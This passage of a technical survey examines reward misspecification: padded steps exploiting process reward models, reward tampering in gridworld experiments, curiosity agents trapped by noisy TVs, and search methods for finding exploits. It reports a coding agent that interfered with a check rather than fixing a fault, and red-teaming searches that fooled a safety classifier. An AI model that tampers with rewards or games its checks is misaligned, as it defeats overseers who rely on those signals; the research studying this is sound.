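Developers face the same choice when they train language models to solve mathematical problems. A reward for the correct final answer is usually a fair measure of success, but on hard problems a model may rarely receive it. Developers can add a *process reward model*, a second model that scores each step of the reasoning.

In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) added such scores to the reward for a correct answer when training a small language model. The model was less accurate than one rewarded only for correct answers. It had learned to pad its solutions with steps of a single word or an emoji. In one example, steps such as "ready" and "nothing" scored only 0.12 and 0.13, but every positive score added to the total, which reached 146.42. As in the bicycle example, the model was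 rewarded for steps that made no progress.

Gao and colleagues tested two repairs. *Clip* subtracts a threshold from each step's score and replaces any positive result with zero. With a threshold of 0.9, a padding step that scored 0.12 would receive a reward of −0.78, and a step that scored 0.9 or more would receive zero. *Delta* rewards the difference between the scores of neighbouring steps, so most of the terms cancel when the rewards are added up, as potentials do. Both repairs put an upper limit on the total reward and made training more stable.

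Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, also attribute the failure to summing step scores. When they trained a model on these sums, it learned to write introductory thoughts, which scored well, without solving the problem, and training collapsed almost at once. They replaced the sum with the lowest score of any step. If three steps score 0.9, 0.9 and −0.5, adding two more at 0.9 raises the sum from 1.3 to 3.1 but leaves the minimum at −0.5. With this change, training on step scores alone gave results comparable to training on checked answers, in about 30% as many training steps.

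Changing how the scores combine can also create new exploits. Cheng and colleagues observed models that wrote only one step or none. *ScalePRM* (2025) describes opposite failures under two ways of averaging. Under one, models split simple operations into many correct steps to raise the share of correct ones. Under the other, they put the whole solution into a single step, which counted as one correct step out of one. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) instead deducts 0.3 when a solution repeats itself without reaching the right answer. This penalty discourages repetition but not exploits the designer didn't anticipate.

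Limiting the total does not make the step scores accurate. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) reports that models trained only on process rewards achieved nearly perfect scores while their accuracy stagnated, and attributes 43% of the gain in reward to style.

Some recent work uses potentials directly. *What Makes a Social Agent's Interactions Effective?* (2026) spreads the reward for a conversation over its turns, with γ = 1 and potentials of zero at the start and end, so the total reward for each conversation is unchanged. *TACO* (2026) applies the same idea to language models that use tools, but acknowledges that the theorem no longer holds exactly, because the training method rescales rewards by comparing groups of attempts.

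*A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) gives a different reason for relaxing the guarantee, namely that the true potentials are unknown in complex environments. This is a good reason to doubt that shaping will speed up learning, but not to doubt that it will preserve the best policy, because the theorem holds even when the potential is wrong.

*Tev* (2026) deliberately gives up the guarantee. It trains agents on long tasks and rewards them for increases in a progress score, which reaches 1 only when the finished work passes the final test. It does not set the final potential to zero, so a failed attempt keeps the credit for its progress. Failed attempts can therefore receive different scores, which gives the learner some guidance even when every attempt fails. Any attempt that passes still outscores any that fails, so the highest-scoring attempts are still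 the desired ones.

But that ordering does not always hold for policies. Suppose one policy passes the test half the time and otherwise makes no progress, while another always reaches a progress score of 0.9 but never passes. The first has the higher pass rate, 0.5 to 0, but the second has the higher average progress score, 0.9 to 0.5. Partial credit cannot change which policy is best if some policy can pass every time. The risk is greatest on hard tasks, where partial credit is most useful.

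The final test can itself be faulty. Cheng and colleagues found that training could collapse within five updates when their answer checker accepted long, highly repetitive responses as correct. A potential would not have prevented this, because it would have left those responses with the highest reward.

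## Removing the objective when its best solution is unwanted

Potential-based shaping leaves J's best solution at the top of the ranking, so it doesn't prevent an exploit. Novelty search looks more promising because it never selects for a high J. If flipping a block brings no advantage in selection, the search has no bias towards flipping it. The search also has no bias towards stacking the block, so the designer still needs a way to recognise a stacked block.

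### What the designer still has to specify

When J stops choosing the parents, four other parts of the specification can remain.

| What remains | What it decides | How an unwanted solution can get through |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator or test environment | Which behaviours are possible and what they lead to | A bug makes an impossible behaviour look real |
| Behaviour description | Which differences between behaviours count | It omits the feature that separates the exploit from the intended solution |
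| Minimal requirement, if there is one | Which candidates can earn novelty | The exploit meets the requirement |
| Success test | Which solution the designer takes, and when the search stops | The exploit passes the test |

In the maze experiments, J guided the search poorly but measured success accurately, so it would have worked well as a success test. A misspecified J is unsuitable both for guiding the search and for judging success. A designer who stops using it to choose parents but then reports the candidate with the highest J is still selecting by the wrong measure, at the end of the search instead of during it.

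Some recent systems for language models search for variety while keeping a strict test of success. In *EliteReplay* (2026), a labeller proposes approaches that could solve a training question, and the search first tries those missing from its archive for that question. Only solutions that a verifier accepts can enter the archive. The list of approaches serves as a behaviour description, and the verifier serves as a success test. Searching for variety doesn't correct the verifier's mistakes, so a wrong solution that the verifier accepts can enter the archive just as a right one can.

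### Less pressure towards an exploit

Ignoring J does change how an exploit spreads. Suppose we select a population of 200 by J, and one candidate finds an exploit that gives it the highest score. If its descendants double every generation, they fill the population after eight generations. Under novelty search, each copy makes the next one less novel. With k = 15, a further copy has zero novelty once the population or archive contains 15 identical behaviours, so the exploit can't take over by being copied.

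This protection is weaker if the exploit has many forms. A block flipped to the left and one flipped to the right end up in different places, so both count as new if the description records the block's position.

Choosing the final solution by J removes the protection. Novelty search would eventually visit every state in landscapes B and C, so picking the state with the highest J would give the same worthless result as a complete search. If the success test measured U instead, the search would find a state worth 10 in either landscape.

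### The chance of finding an exploit

A search that tries more kinds of behaviour has more chances to find an exploit. If each behaviour has a probability p of being one, and the behaviours are independent, then the probability that n behaviours include at least one exploit is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.001, this is about 63% for 1,000 behaviours and 99.995% for 10,000.

Independence means that the chance of an exploit is the same whatever the search has already found. Real searches break this assumption in ways that can lower or raise the chance of finding one. Offspring resemble their parents, so exploits tend to come in families. If the 1,000 behaviours consist of 100 families of ten, and each family is either all exploits or free of them, the probability of finding an exploit falls to about 10%. Novelty search, however, avoids repeating behaviours. If ten of 10,000 possible behaviours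 are exploits, 1,000 different behaviours chosen at random include an exploit about 65% of the time, and a search that covers all 10,000 will find all ten.

Finding an exploit does no harm if the success test rejects it. Suppose exploits always have a higher J than intended solutions. A designer who picks the solution with the highest J gets an exploit whenever the search has found one. The 63% and 99.995% probabilities of finding an exploit are therefore also the probabilities of failure, and a longer search makes failure more likely.

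A separate test that rejects 95% of exploits reduces the risk but does not remove it. Each behaviour now has a 0.005% chance of being an exploit that passes, so the chance of at least one such exploit among 10,000 behaviours is about 39%.

If the search stops at the first candidate that passes, the risk of accepting an exploit depends on how common intended solutions are. Suppose that one behaviour in 10,000 is an intended solution, and that intended solutions always pass. Exploits that pass are half as common, so the first candidate to pass has a one in three chance of being an exploit. If every exploit passed, as might happen with a threshold on J, that chance would rise to 91%.

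A case from the games industry shows how much forced variety can increase the number of exploits a search finds. Fuchs, Gosselin-Grant and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery*, trained agents to score against the computer-controlled goalkeeper in a development version of the ice hockey game NHL 26. Electronic Arts, the company behind the game, wanted to find exploits so that developers could fix them. The researchers first ran ordinary reinforcement learning 20 times with different random seeds. These runs produced only two strategies, with nine runs ending in one type of shot and eleven in another, each taken from nearly the same spot every time.

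The researchers then trained agents one after another and gave no reward for a goal that resembled an earlier agent's strategy. A goal counted as similar if it used the same type of shot from within two metres of the earlier position. In ten rounds over 14 hours, this method found both original strategies and eight others. When the team first showed its results to the game's developers, human testers had already found six of these strategies.

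This method still rewards scoring goals, so it is not pure novelty search. It also leaves people to judge which behaviours are exploits. Fuchs and colleagues write that exploits are hard to define before anyone has seen them, and a high-scoring shot may be one that the developers want players to use. Some agents scored without shooting, which surprised the researchers and at first caused a bug in their setup.

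### Two tasks in which tampering pays

Lehman suggested in 2019 that researchers try evolutionary methods on *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a suite of small environments in which an agent moves around a grid. Each environment has a reward function, which the agent receives, and a performance function, which measures what the designer wants. The first corresponds to J and the second to U.

In *Reward Tampering and Evolutionary Computation*, Nilsen (2021) ran such a test on two environments that allow *reward tampering*, where an agent interferes with the process that produces its reward. Nilsen distinguishes this from exploiting a badly designed reward, but in both cases the solution with the highest J is unwanted, so J is misspecified. Each episode lasted 100 steps, and the algorithms never received the hidden score.

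In Rocks and Diamonds, the agent's task is to push a diamond into a goal area. At each step, it receives 1 if the diamond is there and loses 1 for every rock there. Two switches on the grid reverse the signs of these rewards, one for the diamond and one for the rocks. J is the total reward the agent receives, and U is the hidden score, which always uses the original signs. An agent that delivers only the diamond can reach 93 on both. If an agent flips the rock switch and pushes the diamond and all three rocks into the goal area, J rises by 4 per step while U falls by 2. The highest possible J over an episode is 300.

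In the tomato environment, the agent should water plants by walking over them. A watered plant has a 3% chance of drying out at each step, and the agent receives 0.02 per step for each plant that appears watered. One tile makes all plants appear watered, even dry ones. Walking to this tile and staying there gives the highest possible J, 54.19. The hidden score counts only plants that really are watered, and reinforcement learning agents trained directly on it reach about 15.

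The exploit is harder than the task in Rocks and Diamonds and much easier than the task in the tomato environment.

### Four algorithms and two kinds of description

Nilsen compared four algorithms that all evolved neural networks with the same mutations and crossover. Each had ten runs of one million evaluations per setting. NEAT selected networks by J, and novelty search used k = 15, as in the maze experiments.

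The other two are *quality-diversity* algorithms, which look for many different behaviours and use J to improve each kind. *Novelty search with local competition* keeps a candidate if it is sufficiently novel or has a higher J than its nearest neighbours in behaviour. *MAP-Elites* divides the possible behaviours into cells. It repeatedly picks an occupied cell and varies the network there to produce an offspring. The offspring takes the cell that matches its behaviour if that cell is empty or its occupant has a lower J.

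Each of the three diversity algorithms ran with two behaviour descriptions. The task-specific description for Rocks and Diamonds recorded the final positions of the diamond and the three rocks. For the tomatoes, it recorded how many plants the agent watered and how many different squares the agent visited. Neither description recorded whether the agent had tampered.

The generic description was the list of the agent's 100 moves, which requires no knowledge of the task. With four directions there are 4¹⁰⁰ such lists, too many for MAP-Elites to give each one its own cell, so it used the number of moves in each direction instead.

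The table gives the median, over ten runs, of the highest hidden score in the final population.

| Algorithm | Rocks, task-specific | Rocks, generic | Tomatoes, task-specific | Tomatoes, generic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty search | 93 | 0 | 11.22 | 8.94 |
| Novelty search with local competition | 93 | 93 | 13.17 | 8.32 |
| MAP-Elites | 93 | 93 | 13.49 | 11.70 |

NEAT did badly in both environments. In Rocks and Diamonds, its best networks earned a high J by tampering. The highest hidden score in the population fell to 0, and the average fell to about −50. In the tomato environment, the hidden score stayed low throughout.

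With the task-specific description, all three diversity algorithms found the intended solution to Rocks and Diamonds in all ten runs. With the generic description, novelty search failed in both environments. On Rocks and Diamonds, the two quality-diversity algorithms still kept the intended solution in many runs, and the difference between descriptions was not statistically significant for either. In the tomato environment, all three algorithms did significantly worse with the generic description.

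Networks that tamper can still earn points on the hidden tomato score, because some plants start out watered and dry slowly. Under the generic description, every network that novelty search with local competition produced ended up tampering, yet the highest hidden score was 8.32. If 8.32 is the baseline for a population of tamperers and 15 represents good watering, task-specific novelty search closed about 43% of the gap and task-specific MAP-Elites about 77%.

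Small differences between these scores mean little. Plants dry out at random, so the highest score in a population partly reflects luck and tends to be higher in a larger population. MAP-Elites can keep thousands of networks, while NEAT had 200. Generic MAP-Elites has a median of 11.70, slightly above the 11.22 of task-specific novelty search, yet Nilsen counts task-specific novelty search among the successes and describes generic MAP-Elites as unable to find solutions with a high hidden score.

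### Finding, keeping and choosing an intended solution

Nilsen concludes that evolutionary algorithms are useful against reward tampering and that behavioural diversity is crucial. This conclusion combines three results that the experiment supports to different degrees: finding an intended solution, keeping it until the end of the search, and choosing it from the final population.

The diversity algorithms clearly ended with better hidden scores than NEAT. But NEAT's best hidden score started reasonably high and then declined, so it failed partly because it lost good solutions it had already found.

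The experiment also had no random-selection arm. In the maze experiments, that arm separated the effect of seeking novelty from the effect of ignoring J. The omission matters most for Rocks and Diamonds, where the intended solution is short. A score of 93 means the diamond is in the goal for 93 of the 100 steps, so the agent delivers it in about eight moves. There are only 4⁸ = 65,536 sequences of eight moves. A network doesn't produce every sequence with equal probability, and it must also leave the diamond in place afterwards. Even so, an unguided search might find the solution in a million trials.

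The task-specific descriptions also contained a good deal of information about U. In Rocks and Diamonds, the final positions of the diamond and rocks are enough to calculate the hidden reward for the last step. The number of plants watered is close to a definition of the tomato task, and Nilsen acknowledges that this description may be unrealistically specific. Novelty search therefore had to find unusual values of something closely related to U, and it failed when the description no longer contained this information.

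Pure novelty search can lose a solution because it stops rewarding it once it is familiar. Between 600,000 and 800,000 evaluations, some of the task-specific runs on Rocks and Diamonds lost the intended solution, although all ten had it at the end. Some of the generic runs found safe solutions between 200,000 and 400,000 evaluations and lost them permanently.

The quality-diversity algorithms keep the solution with the highest J of each kind, so the intended solution survives if no other solution of its kind has a higher J. The task-specific description of Rocks and Diamonds nearly guarantees this. If the diamond ends in the goal and all the rocks stay outside it, flipping the rock switch adds no reward and flipping the diamond switch loses reward. Among behaviours with those final positions, the same behaviour therefore maximises both J and U, except when a rock passes through the goal on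 its way elsewhere. MAP-Elites groups several final positions in one cell, so the match is not exact, but both quality-diversity algorithms kept the intended solution in all ten runs.

The tomato description gives no such guarantee. Two agents that water the same number of plants and visit the same number of squares fall in the same cell, even if one finishes on the tampering tile. That agent then has the higher J and takes the cell. Quality diversity therefore replaces a single comparison by J with a separate one in each cell, and each of these can favour an exploit.

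The generic runs on Rocks and Diamonds also got worse over time. The quality-diversity algorithms kept the safest solution early on, but a growing share of the population tampered as the search continued. By the end, the average hidden score was close to −100 for novelty search with local competition and about −50 for MAP-Elites. A designer who stopped earlier would have had more safe solutions to choose from, but couldn't have known this without the hidden score.

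In several settings, the final populations contained far more tampering agents than intended solutions. The hidden score distinguished the two, but a designer with a real task has no such score. In both environments, picking the agent with the highest J from the quality-diversity populations would have returned a tampering agent.

In a later version of the study, the researchers tried a better method. They ranked the final population by J and checked solutions from the top down, discarding each one that cheated until they reached one that didn't. This found a safe solution that performed well in every quality-diversity population they tested. But they counted a solution as safe if its hidden score equalled its J in three trials, so the demonstration relied on information withheld from the search. It shows that the populations contained usable solutions and how many checks a perfect inspector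 would need to find one.

An imperfect inspector has a harder job, because the most successful exploits come first in the list. If 50 tampering agents rank above the first safe one, and the inspector independently misses each with a probability of 2%, the chance of accepting at least one of them is about 64%. Automating the inspection is also difficult. Every detector that Pan and colleagues tested did little better than chance, or worse, on at least one task. Lehman suggests letting people choose which candidates breed during the search, but notes that the work is monotonous and tiring. People can also be fooled. If they select a cleaning robot after a quick glance at the room, they might choose one that hides the mess under a rug.

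Knowing a little about the task sometimes allows a better test. In Rocks and Diamonds, an agent that doesn't tamper can earn at most 1 per step, so any J above 100 proves tampering. This check needs no hidden score and would remove the highest-scoring exploits, though it would miss a tampering agent with a J of 100 or less.

If the designer can recognise cheating, a simpler alternative is to forbid it and run the search again. A diverse population is most useful when another run would take a lot of time or computation, because the designer can look for a replacement among the solutions already found.

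### Why easy tampering did more damage

The best exploit in Rocks and Diamonds requires more skill than the intended solution. To carry out the exploit, an agent has to reach the rock switch and push four objects into the goal, while the intended solution requires pushing only one. A search can therefore find the intended solution first, and a diversity algorithm then only has to keep it.

In the tomato environment, the order is reversed. NEAT and both quality-diversity algorithms found the tampering tile within their first 100 evaluations, which suggests that the exploit is easier to find than the earlier assumption of one in a thousand implied. Watering the plants well is much harder, because the agent has to respond to whichever ones have dried out.

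Nilsen suggests that the easy reward removed the need for more capable agents. An agent that is beginning to water plants has a lower J than one that walks to the tile, so selection may discard it before its descendants become good at the intended task. This explanation fits NEAT and the quality-diversity algorithms, which all use J, but not pure novelty search, where a high J gives tampering no advantage. For novelty search, the difficulty of the task and the choice of description are more likely explanations.

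The generic description made the problem worse because agents can take many routes to the same tile, and each route gives a different list of moves. Novelty search with local competition could therefore fill its population with agents that had different descriptions but all tampered.

In Rocks and Diamonds, the same freedom may have helped. Delivering the diamond takes only a few moves, so many different lists of moves are compatible with the intended solution. Generic MAP-Elites kept more agents near the best hidden score than the task-specific version, which had to fill its cells with different arrangements of rocks and diamonds, most of them bad.

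Nilsen regards the two environments as minimal safety checks and notes that success in them guarantees nothing about real tasks. With only two environments, the experiment also can't separate the effect of easier tampering from the effects of other differences between them, such as the randomness of the tomatoes. A direct test would keep one task fixed and vary the distance between the agent and the tampering switch.

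### Later work on the same gridworlds

Nobody appears to have repeated Nilsen's comparison, though later studies have used the same suite with different methods. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) revisits it with agents built on language models, and *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) uses five of its environments to test agents that receive a simple external danger signal.

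A danger signal provides information about U, which variety alone doesn't. In one of the five environments, an agent must move a box out of its way. The safe route scores 43 on both J and U, while the unsafe route scores 45 on J and 35 on U. J is therefore slightly misspecified, because the unsafe route scores 2 points higher on it. An agent that learns which outcome is dangerous can give up those 2 points to gain 8 on U.

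Not every environment in the suite tests for misspecification in this sense. In the study's version of a boat race, the safe policy has a J of 10 and the hacking policy −5. An agent that maximised J would choose the safe policy, so an agent that hacks there has failed to optimise J. Anyone who repeats Nilsen's experiment on more of these environments would first need to check that the unwanted solution has the higher J.

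### Using variety to look for exploits

A diverse search can also help with a misspecified J when the purpose is to find exploits. Lehman proposed using evolution to expose hidden flaws in trained systems, and *Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses novelty search and quality diversity to find varied faults in trained policies. The designer can then repair J or the tested system before relying on it.

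In *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models*, Shihab and Afrin (2026) used MAP-Elites to attack process reward models for mathematics. They took correct solutions, edited them so that the final answer was wrong, and checked whether the reward model's score went up. Five types of edit at five sizes gave 25 cells, and each cell kept the edit that raised the score most. A separate check confirmed that every exploit had a wrong final answer, so the success test did not depend on the score under attack.

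For one model, the search found 44 exploits when the overall score was the average of the step scores, and only one when it was the lowest step score. Padding explains most of the difference. Extra high-scoring steps can raise an average, much as they raised the sums in Cheng and colleagues' example, but they can't raise the lowest score.

A search can cover most of the cells and still miss a severe exploit. Shihab and Afrin show this on an artificial grid of 576 cells, each with a known severity. After a search covered 96% of the cells and the researchers repaired them, the worst remaining exploit was still 62% as severe as the worst original one. At 99.8% coverage, with one cell left, the figure was 15%.

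A worst-case guarantee needs more than a count of cells. Suppose that every possible attack lies within a distance r of a tested one, that no tested attack gains more than ε, and that the gain changes by at most L per unit of distance. Then no attack can gain more than ε + Lr, which is 0.25 when ε = 0.05, L = 0.5 and r = 0.4. But L and r are difficult to know for something as varied as written reasoning, and a grid of 25 cells doesn't provide them.

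Shihab and Afrin also trained a model on the exploits they had found and then attacked it again. The share of successful attacks fell from 14.8% to between 3.7% and 7.4%, and the largest gain fell from 0.333 to between 0.177 and 0.212. They attribute the improvement to training on exploits rather than to the diversity of the archive.

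## When the measure of novelty or interest is itself exploited

A novelty score is also a written objective. A search that selects behaviours for being different will maximise difference, but the designer usually wants something more specific. For example, the robots that wandered out through the hard maze's missing walls showed new but useless behaviour.

For a score of this kind, J is how much a behaviour differs from earlier ones, and U is how useful or meaningful the difference is. Repeating a behaviour makes it familiar, so no single behaviour keeps the highest J, and it is better to compare whole policies by the total novelty each collects over a run. The score is misspecified if the highest total comes from differences the designer doesn't care about, such as Nilsen's many routes to the same tampering tile.

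### Rewarding an agent for surprise

Reinforcement learning researchers often measure novelty by surprise. They give the agent a "curiosity" reward for reaching situations that it predicts badly. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, compute this reward as follows:

1. The agent makes an observation x and takes an action a.
2. A neural network f, the *forward model*, predicts a numerical summary of the next observation.
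3. The agent makes the next observation, x′, and a second network, φ, computes its actual summary.
4. The agent receives the squared distance between the two summaries as its reward, and the forward model learns from the same transition.

The reward is therefore

r = ‖f(x, a) − φ(x′)‖²

It should be high in unfamiliar places, where the forward model has had little training, and fall as the agent returns to them. But the expected error has two parts:

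expected error = (prediction − average outcome)² + variance of the outcome

Training reduces the first part but not the second. For example, if a pixel is on or off with equal probability, the best prediction is 0.5, and the squared error is 0.25 every time. A screen of 200 such pixels gives a total squared error of 50, however long the agent watches it.

Suppose a new room gives an error of 100 on the first visit, and the forward model halves this error on each later visit. The forward model has already learned to predict 0.5 for every pixel on the screen.

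| Visit | Error in the room | Error at the screen | Fall in error after visiting the room | Fall in error after watching the screen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| 2 | 50 | 50 | 25 | 0 |
| 3 | 25 | 50 | 12.5 | 0 |
| 4 | 12.5 | 50 | 6.25 | 0 |

The room gives at most 200 in total, and the screen passes that on the fifth visit. In a long enough run, watching the screen earns more than exploring any finite number of rooms. Researchers call this the *noisy TV problem*. An agent that stays in front of the screen has found the policy with the highest J, so the curiosity reward is misspecified, not deceptive.

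Burda and colleagues note that the same thing happens even when the outcome isn't truly random, if the forward model is too simple to learn the pattern or the agent can't see the information it needs to predict what comes next.

### Games, mazes and a television

Surprise is often a good stand-in for progress in games. Burda and colleagues trained agents on curiosity alone in 54 environments, including 48 Atari games, and used the game scores only to evaluate them. The agents scored higher than random play in 70% or 75% of the Atari games, depending on how the second network summarised the observations.

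In Breakout, a player hits bricks with a ball. Each hit makes the remaining pattern more complicated and harder to predict, while losing the last life brings back the familiar starting pattern. An agent that seeks surprise therefore hits bricks and stays alive. Burda and colleagues suggest that designers often lead players through new situations as they progress, so novelty and game rewards tend to coincide. In some games novelty and rewards did not coincide, and the curious agent could do worse than random play.

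Burda and colleagues did not see the noisy TV problem in their game experiments, so they built a test for it, a maze of nine rooms with a reward of 1 at the goal in the room furthest from the start. Agents that received only this reward never found the goal, but agents that also received a curiosity reward typically learned to reach it every time. They then added a television and an action that switched it to a random channel. This slowed learning drastically, although some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently with enough training.

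The goal reward in this maze was correct but gave the agent no guidance along the way. Curiosity provided that guidance, but it also rewarded behaviour that nobody wanted. The theorem on potential-based shaping does not rule this out, because prediction error is not a difference between the potentials of two states.

*Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) reported the same problem with a similar prediction-error reward in Montezuma's Revenge, a game where the agent explores connected rooms and rarely scores. The version tested sometimes repeated the agent's last action at random, so near the boundary between two rooms, the forward model couldn't predict whether one more step would take the agent across. The agent ended up moving back and forth between the two rooms. Its average score was 400, compared with 2,497 for an agent without any exploration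 reward.

### Changing what counts as new

Given the table above, one repair is to reward the fall in prediction error instead of the error itself. Watching the screen then brings no reward, because it doesn't improve the predictions. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) traces this idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work in 1991, soon after he had proposed using prediction error as a reward. But measuring improvement takes a lot of computation, so the method is difficult to use at scale.

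Another approach is to ignore whatever the agent can't affect. A network learns to infer the agent's action from the observations before and after it, and the curiosity reward uses only the features that help with this. Those features should exclude random background noise. But if the agent has a remote control, the picture on the television depends on its actions, and the problem returns.

*Random network distillation*, which Burda and colleagues introduced in their second paper, changes the prediction task. One network, with fixed random weights, converts each observation into a list of numbers. A second network learns to predict that list from the same observation. The correct answer is always the same for a given observation, so the error can fall even when the agent can't predict what it will observe next. The agent that used this error as a reward averaged 8,152 points on Montezuma's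 Revenge, and the best agents often found 22 of the 24 rooms on the first level.

Random network distillation would handle a television that switches between a few fixed pictures, because the second network would eventually learn them all. *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) points out that a television with an endless supply of new pictures could still hold the agent's attention forever. Burda and colleagues also found that once their agent had collected all the rewards it could reliably get, it often stayed near dangerous objects and jumped back and forth over a moving skull. They suggest that these situations stayed rare in its experience because they were hard to reach.

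The new reward didn't solve every search problem either. To finish the first level, an agent must save two keys for the last two doors instead of using them on doors that are easier to find. Opening the easier doors brings an immediate reward, and the novelty reward for saving the keys was too small to outweigh it, so the agent rarely saved them.

*Curiosity-Critic* (2026) returns to the idea of rewarding improvement. It tests curiosity rewards on a grid of 900 cells, where 450 cells each show a fixed 200-pixel image and noisy cells show a new random image on every visit. Success is measured by how well the forward model predicts the 450 fixed images after 35,000 steps. Two curiosity rewards from 1991 led to average errors of 7.1 and 2.9, compared with 2.3 for random movement. An error of 7.1 is about what a model would get by predicting 0.5 for every pixel of a random on-off image. The second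 reward's result is less conclusive because individual runs overlap, with an error of 2.4 in the best of its five runs and 3.1 in the worst of the five with random movement. Success is easy to judge on this grid because the designer knows which cells are noise, but in most tasks nobody knows which observations are noise.

The same fault can occur when novelty is measured as a distance instead of a prediction error. Dharna and colleagues report that Peter Whidden trained an agent to play Pokémon Red and rewarded it for screens that differed enough from those in a stored collection. The collection is similar to the archive in novelty search, with the screen image as the behaviour description. The agent left the first room quickly, then stayed in a part of the starting town where animated water, flowers and characters kept producing screens that counted as new.

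Whidden fixed this by requiring a larger difference before a screen counted as new, and the agent began to explore the rest of the map. But a higher threshold can also hide important changes that look small, such as picking up an item. Under Kistemaker and Whiteson's rule, the description should treat two pictures of the same flowers at different moments as identical, because they offer the same prospects for progress. Describing the scene in words such as "flowers" might achieve this, but Dharna and colleagues warn that an agent could then find endless novelty in the new description.

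### Asking a language model what is interesting

Rewarding an agent only for what it can learn excludes noise but leaves many trivial variations, such as collecting three pieces of wood after learning to collect two. In *OMNI* ("open-endedness via models of human notions of interestingness", 2023), Zhang, Lehman and colleagues filtered tasks by telling a language model which ones an agent already did well and asking which others would be interesting to learn. The agent then trained mainly on tasks that were labelled interesting by the model and were suitably difficult. Language models learn from text written by people, so their answers partly reflect what people find worthwhile. In the researchers' tests, these agents did better than agents that chose tasks at random or by learning progress alone.

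*OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the language model a larger role by having it propose a new task and write the code for a simulated environment, including its reward function and its test of success. A language model also compares the new task with similar ones in an archive and decides whether it is interesting enough to keep.

J is now a model's rating instead of a formula, while U is how interesting a person would find the task after watching it. The two can differ when the description sounds more interesting than the task is. For example, the model may rate a "rescue mission" as interesting when it only requires walking to a box. The risk is greater when the search also produces the text or code given to the model, because it can then find material that gets a high rating for reasons other than how interesting the task is. In OMNI-EPIC, the generated reward function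 and success test can also be faulty, even if the task itself is interesting.

A judge may also reject something valuable. Cao and Yang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Representations*, argue that the value of a new concept may depend on problems that nobody can yet express, so an existing evaluator may be unable to measure it. An archive with such a judge could discard the stepping stones that a search for novelty should preserve. Cao and Yang argue about what future systems would need and don't test how often evaluators fail in this way.

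### Was the variety false, or the quality?

Some quality-diversity systems use a language model or a trained classifier to place solutions in the archive or to rate them. If the archive fills with bad solutions, the designer needs to know whether the placement or the rating was wrong.

ACES, a system for generating programming puzzles, used one language model to write puzzles and another to label the skills needed to solve them. The goal was to fill an archive with puzzles for every combination of ten skills. A separate step checked that the code was correct. Dharna and colleagues report that in one experiment, which started with only three puzzles, the labels no longer matched the code. The second model labelled simple, unrelated programs with sophisticated skills, and most of the archive appeared full.

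The search had exploited the diversity measure. The correctness check could not reveal this, because a program can run correctly without requiring the skills on its label, and neither could the archive's coverage figure, which counted the false labels. To find the problem, a person would have had to compare puzzles from different parts of the archive and check whether they needed different skills. The researchers fixed it by changing the labeller's input so that it had to base its labels on the code itself.

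Rainbow Teaming searched for many kinds of prompts that make a language model produce unsafe responses, so that developers could find the model's weaknesses. It used MAP-Elites to keep an archive of the highest-scoring prompt of each kind. The score was a trained classifier's estimate of the probability that the response was unsafe. Mikayel Samvelyan, one of the researchers, told Dharna and colleagues that the search also found prompts that misled the classifier into rating safe responses as unsafe, and the archive filled with prompts that didn't work.

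The search had exploited the quality score, not the measure that sorted the prompts by kind. Sorting gave little protection because each part of the archive kept its highest-scoring prompt, and the same classifier scored them all. The researchers replaced the score with a judge that compared responses, which proved harder to exploit.

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a coding agent rewrites its own code. The system tests each new version on programming problems and keeps an archive of versions, so that later changes can start from many different ancestors. In a separate case study, the researchers used the system to reduce a fault in which agents reported using tools they had not used. One version got a perfect score on the check for this fault by interfering with the check instead of fixing the fault. The paper calls this "objective hacking".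 Here too the search gamed a quality score, and keeping a varied archive doesn't show whether a high score is genuine.

### Evolving the objectives themselves

Bolouri, Mehenni and Toyama (2026), in *Habitats*, try to produce a variety of behaviours by evolving the reward functions that agents learn from. Each member of the population is a pair, consisting of a reward function written as a short program and a policy trained to maximise it. A new generation takes shape in five steps:

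1. The system trains a policy on each new reward function, with a fixed amount of practice.
2. It scores every policy under every reward function in the population.
3. It keeps a pair only if its policy scores at least as high on its own reward as every other policy in the population, and higher than a policy that acts at random.
4. A language model called the Planner reads the survivors and their scores, chooses up to three parents for each new reward, and describes the behaviour to aim for.
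5. A second language-model component, the Mutator, turns this description into code.

In the following example, only pair A survives.

| | Score under reward A | Score under reward B |
|---|---|---|
| Policy trained on A | 10 | 8 |
| Policy trained on B | 6 | 7 |
| Random policy | 1 | 2 |

A policy trained on reward B can improve on random behaviour and still do worse under B than a policy trained on reward A. Something similar happened in one run with a simulated card table, where a policy that had learned one arithmetic puzzle did well on several other rewards and displaced the policies trained on them. The Planner and Mutator later produced new rewards that brought back a wider range of behaviour.

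Habitats has no fixed task, but it still has objectives. Each policy maximises a written reward, and the survival rule is a fixed written test for every pair. This rule selects for rewards that an agent can learn in the available time and that no other policy satisfies better. A purely random reward is therefore unlikely to survive. The four policies and the random policy would each have an equal chance of the highest score, so the pair would survive one round of scoring with a probability of one in five, and two rounds with a probability of one in 25.

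The survival rule doesn't test whether a behaviour is useful, so a reward for lying still in an unusual position could survive if an agent could learn the behaviour and no other policy did it better. The rule also doesn't compare the behaviour with the Planner's description. The system checks that each reward program has valid syntax and runs without errors. If a program passed these checks but still contained a mistake, a policy that exploited the mistake could survive by earning the highest score.

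Diversity affects the search only through the Planner, which receives a measure of diversity but doesn't have to increase it. To calculate this measure, the system rescales the scores under each reward to range from 0 to 1, then compares the policies' lists of scores by cosine distance, which depends on the angle between them.

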